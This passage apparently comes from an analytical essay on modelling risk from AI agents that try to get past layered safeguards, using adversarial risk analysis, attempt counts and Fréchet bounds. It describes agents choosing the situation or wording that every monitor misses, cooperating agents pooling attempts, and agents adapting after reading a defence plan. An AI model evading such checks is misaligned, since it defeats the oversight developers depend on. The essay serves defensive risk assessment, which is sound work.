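In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell said that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards "can provide a different risk ranking and may underestimate the risk". The table above shows both effects. We should expect underestimation when the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears, because an average over possible attacks can never exceed the worst of them. The bioterrorism model used invented data, so it cannot show how large the error was in the department's real assessment. Parnell and his co-authors would still use conventional risk analysis to estimate attackers' capabilities,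 targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack.

Adding the recovery step can reverse which repair is better. Suppose that getting past both layers does 100 units of harm, but that the developer can undo 95 of them if the breach came through the third situation, perhaps because a backup survives. The expected lasting harm is then 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 units for the third situation and 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit for each of the other two. An agent that wants lasting harm will pick the first or second. Repairing both of those lowers the expected lasting harm to 0.8 units, while repairing only the third leaves it at 1.

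The best defence also depends on the agent's goal. If the agent only wants to get past the layers, it will pick the third situation. Repairing that situation would lead it to choose the first or second instead and raise the expected harm from 0.8 units to 1. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently wanted mainly to learn how a scorer worked, so a developer who modelled them as trying to do damage could have chosen the wrong defence.

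### Probabilities for an opponent's choice

Finding an attacker's best response requires knowing what the attacker wants and believes. Game theory commonly assumes this away by treating it as common knowledge: each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that the other knows its own. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, proposed a method that takes only the defender's side and treats everything the defender does not know about the attacker as uncertain. In outline, it has four steps:

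1. The defender describes the attacker's decision, including the options, what the attacker might value and how likely the attacker might think each attack is to succeed. Each unknown gets a probability distribution instead of a single value.
2. A computer draws one value from each distribution and finds the best attack for an attacker with those values.
3. It repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which a given attack comes out best is the defender's probability for that attack.
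4. The defender chooses the defence with the best expected result under those probabilities.

Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, work through an example of deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the United States. A hijacking succeeds with probability 0.1 if there are marshals and 0.8 if there are not. The defender assigns a successful hijacking a utility of 0 with marshals and 10 without, and any other outcome a utility of 80 with marshals and 100 without. The defender thinks there is an 80% chance of facing one kind of terrorist and a 20% chance of facing another. Ten thousand draws gave a probability of attack of 0.84 for the first kind and 0.39 for the second, or 0.75 overall. The expected utility was then 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without.

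With these utilities, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of attack is above about 31%, so the recommendation would be the same even if the estimate of 0.75 were much too high. It could also remain the better choice after being made public. Marshals give an expected utility of at least 72 even if terrorists always attack, whereas without marshals the expected utility would fall to 28 if terrorists learned of their absence and attacked.

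Predicting an attacker's choice can lead to an endless regress, because the choice may depend on what the attacker expects the defender to do, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects. Rios and Rios Insua stop the regress when the defender has no more information. The defender then uses a distribution that favours no answer, such as one that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and checks whether the recommendation depends on it. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that people rarely reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. This helps a defender facing people, but an AI system might not have the same limit.

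Banks and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about an opponent's aims and resources from uncertainty about how the opponent makes decisions. The second kind is hard to avoid with AI agents, because behaviour that training has reinforced may look like pursuit of a goal when it is not. In *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016), the defender assigns probabilities directly to the attacker's decisions, conditional on what the defender has done, so the method does not assume that the attacker chooses optimally. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) combines accidents and deliberate acts in a single diagram, with a physical threat as a chance event and a cyber threat as an attacker's decision. An analyst of AI safeguards could likewise model an agent's ordinary mistakes as chance events and its deliberate evasions as decisions.

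### Attempts instead of hours

The shock models measure failures per hour or per year, but an attacker may work faster or slower than past attackers. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) uses the attacker's effort, measured by the number of attempts, as the security equivalent of time to failure.

They studied a motor controller with three encrypted communication channels. An attacker who finds the keys to two of them can forge messages and make the controller act dangerously. Suppose the attacker has tried a tenth of the possible keys, testing each one on every channel. If the channels share a key, the attacker has a 10% chance of having found it. If each has its own randomly chosen key, the chance of having found at least two is 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³, or 2.8%.

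That advantage disappears once the attacker has tried half the keys. An attacker who finds a flaw that rules out most keys gets there much sooner, and Gashi and colleagues warn that separate keys will not fix a substantial weakness in the encryption. Adding channels can also create new risks, because any of them may reveal confidential information. An extra AI monitor with access to private data could create a similar risk.

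Counting attempts separates the effect of an agent's speed, which lets it make more attempts per hour, from the effect of its knowledge, which lets it succeed in fewer. In the original ten-situation example, an agent that knows about the third situation gets past both layers on 16% of attempts, so it needs about six on average. If the developer stops it after three attempts, it has a 41% chance of getting through, compared with about 5% for an agent that meets situations at random. Running ten times faster would not help it under this limit. But the limit works only if the developer notices failed attempts and counts those of cooperating agents together. If each of the 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident had been allowed three attempts, the group would have had about 3,600.

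### Bounds that assume no attacker probabilities

An analyst who cannot predict an attacker's choice can still limit the probability that two layers both fail. If their failure probabilities are p_A and p_B, then

max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p_A, p_B)

The upper limit holds because the two layers cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. The lower limit holds because if their failure rates add up to more than 100%, some of their failures must coincide. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends using them unless the developer has shown that the layers fail independently.

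In the ten-situation example, the 16% figure for the third situation is based on the assumption that the two layers miss attempts independently. Without that assumption, both layers could miss up to 40% of attempts there, if they missed exactly the same ones. In every other situation, the lower of the two miss rates is 2%, so both layers miss at most 2% of attempts. The probability that both layers miss any one attempt is therefore at most 40% however the agent divides its attempts among the situations, and the analyst does not need to assign probabilities to the agent's choices.

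The bound can also guide repairs. Repairing the first and second situations leaves the bound at 40%, while reducing B's miss rate to 2% in the third lowers it to 2%. This supports the same repair as two-level optimization, but without assuming independence within a situation.

*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* describes a related way to defend against bioterrorism, which divides a limited budget among possible defences to minimise the greatest risk an attacker could create. Banks and colleagues object to game theory partly because its solutions tend to be pessimistic and expensive, when opponents are often less ruthless or calculating than the theory assumes. Their objection is stronger for defences against ordinary misusers than for defences against an agent that can find the worst situation.

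But the bound assumes that the individual miss rates hold under attack. Each layer's 40% is an average over many ways of presenting the third situation. If the agent can also choose the wording, it may find one that both layers always miss, which would make joint failure certain. The agent might also know of a situation missing from the developer's list. Repeated attempts weaken the bound too, because the limit on the chance of at least one success grows by 40 percentage points per attempt. By the third attempt the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer provides any information about the risk.

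Bounds based only on individual rates can become useless when a system has many components. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) considers systems in which every component must work. If there are four components and each works 75% of the time, the guaranteed minimum for all four working together is zero. The paper calls such a figure "right and useless". Data on how the components behave together can raise the minimum. In one of the paper's tests, using more of this data raised it from about 0.25 to 0.41.

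For layers that back one another up, measuring how often pairs fail together can similarly lower the upper limit on how often all of them do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses an illustrative robot whose three layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. From those rates alone, all three could fail together up to 5% of the time. Each pair is assumed to fail together 2% of the time, which lowers the limit to 2%, because all three layers cannot fail together more often than any two of them do. The paper's assumed rate for all three is 0.4%, ten times the rate expected if the layers failed independently.

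### When the agent outthinks the analyst

The developer's decision node requires the developer's options and values. The other models require the analyst to have different knowledge about the agent.

| Model | Agent's goals | Agent's information | Agent's options | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probabilities by capability | Nothing | Nothing | How often each situation arises at each level | Expected number of uses |
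| Two-level optimization or defender-attacker-defender tree | What the agent wants | What it knows about the defence | A complete list | How many it can make |
| Adversarial risk analysis | A distribution over possible goals | A distribution over possible beliefs | A complete list | A number or distribution |
| Bound over listed situations | Nothing | Nothing | A complete list, with miss rates that hold under attack | An upper limit |

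Three of the four rows require a complete list of options, which is the input that an agent's capability makes hardest to supply. A chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win but cannot predict the moves. An analyst trying to find a more capable agent's best response has the same problem.

The answer is still informative, because an agent that can find and use every option on the list can do at least as well as the analyst's best attack. Once the third situation is repaired, the 1% figure is therefore a minimum for a well-informed agent that wants to get past the layers, and reporting it as a maximum would be a mistake.

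A different problem is that the agent may read the analysis and change its behaviour in response. Brown and Cox showed how an attacker could defeat a published ranking of likely attacks by choosing one the defender did not expect. Two-level optimization is less exposed to this because it already assumes that the attacker responds to the chosen defence. A defence that depends on a forecast of the agent's beliefs is more vulnerable, since reading the forecast may change those beliefs. A developer can test for this problem by recalculating as if the agent knew the whole plan, as in the example of the marshals. The analysis could also reveal a weakness the agent had not found.

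### Models built for AI

For AI, probabilistic risk assessment is mainly a way to organise expert judgement. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure in which assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities to act, then trace how these could lead to harm in society. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record their evidence and assumptions. Because there is little historical data, they use broad bands, for example a factor of ten wide, instead of precise probabilities.

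With broad probability bands, an assessor can sometimes pick the right band despite uncertainty about dependence. If one band runs from 10% to 100%, it contains both the 16% estimate and the 40% bound for the third situation. But the 1.8% rate for ordinary use falls in the band below, so an assessor who overlooked the agent's ability to choose would still pick the wrong band.

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can generate new paths to failure that standard event diagrams do not include. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a controller whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Their systematic search for hazards should lengthen the list of situations, but it can't guarantee that the list is complete.

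Some methods from 2026 deal directly with dependence between safeguards. *SAGE* (2026) includes a term for the probability that a common cause defeats every layer. The method cannot certify a joint miss rate below that term, however many layers the developer adds, so the term plays much the same role as the lethal shock in Atwood's model. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, estimates how much of the same information two defences rely on and uses a beta factor to limit the remaining dependence. It is sensible to choose defences that use different features, but they may still fail together. Yang's text rules and AI judges worked very differently, yet they failed together much more often on risky code than on the main set of actions.

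Finding numbers for these models is the harder task. In *SAGE*, the developer measures the common-cause term. Its formal results cover outsiders who adapt their prompts but can make only a limited number of requests, and exclude stolen model weights and interference with training. A measurement against one such outsider may not hold for another, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found when they changed the attack on their guard model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

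More tests narrow the uncertainty only for the kinds of situation they sample. According to *R-BED*, 2,995 independent trials without a failure allow a developer to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, if the trials come from the conditions the system will face. If a situation that both layers always miss comes up once in a million ordinary uses, as in the earlier example, there is a 99.7% chance that it would not appear in any of the 2,995 trials.
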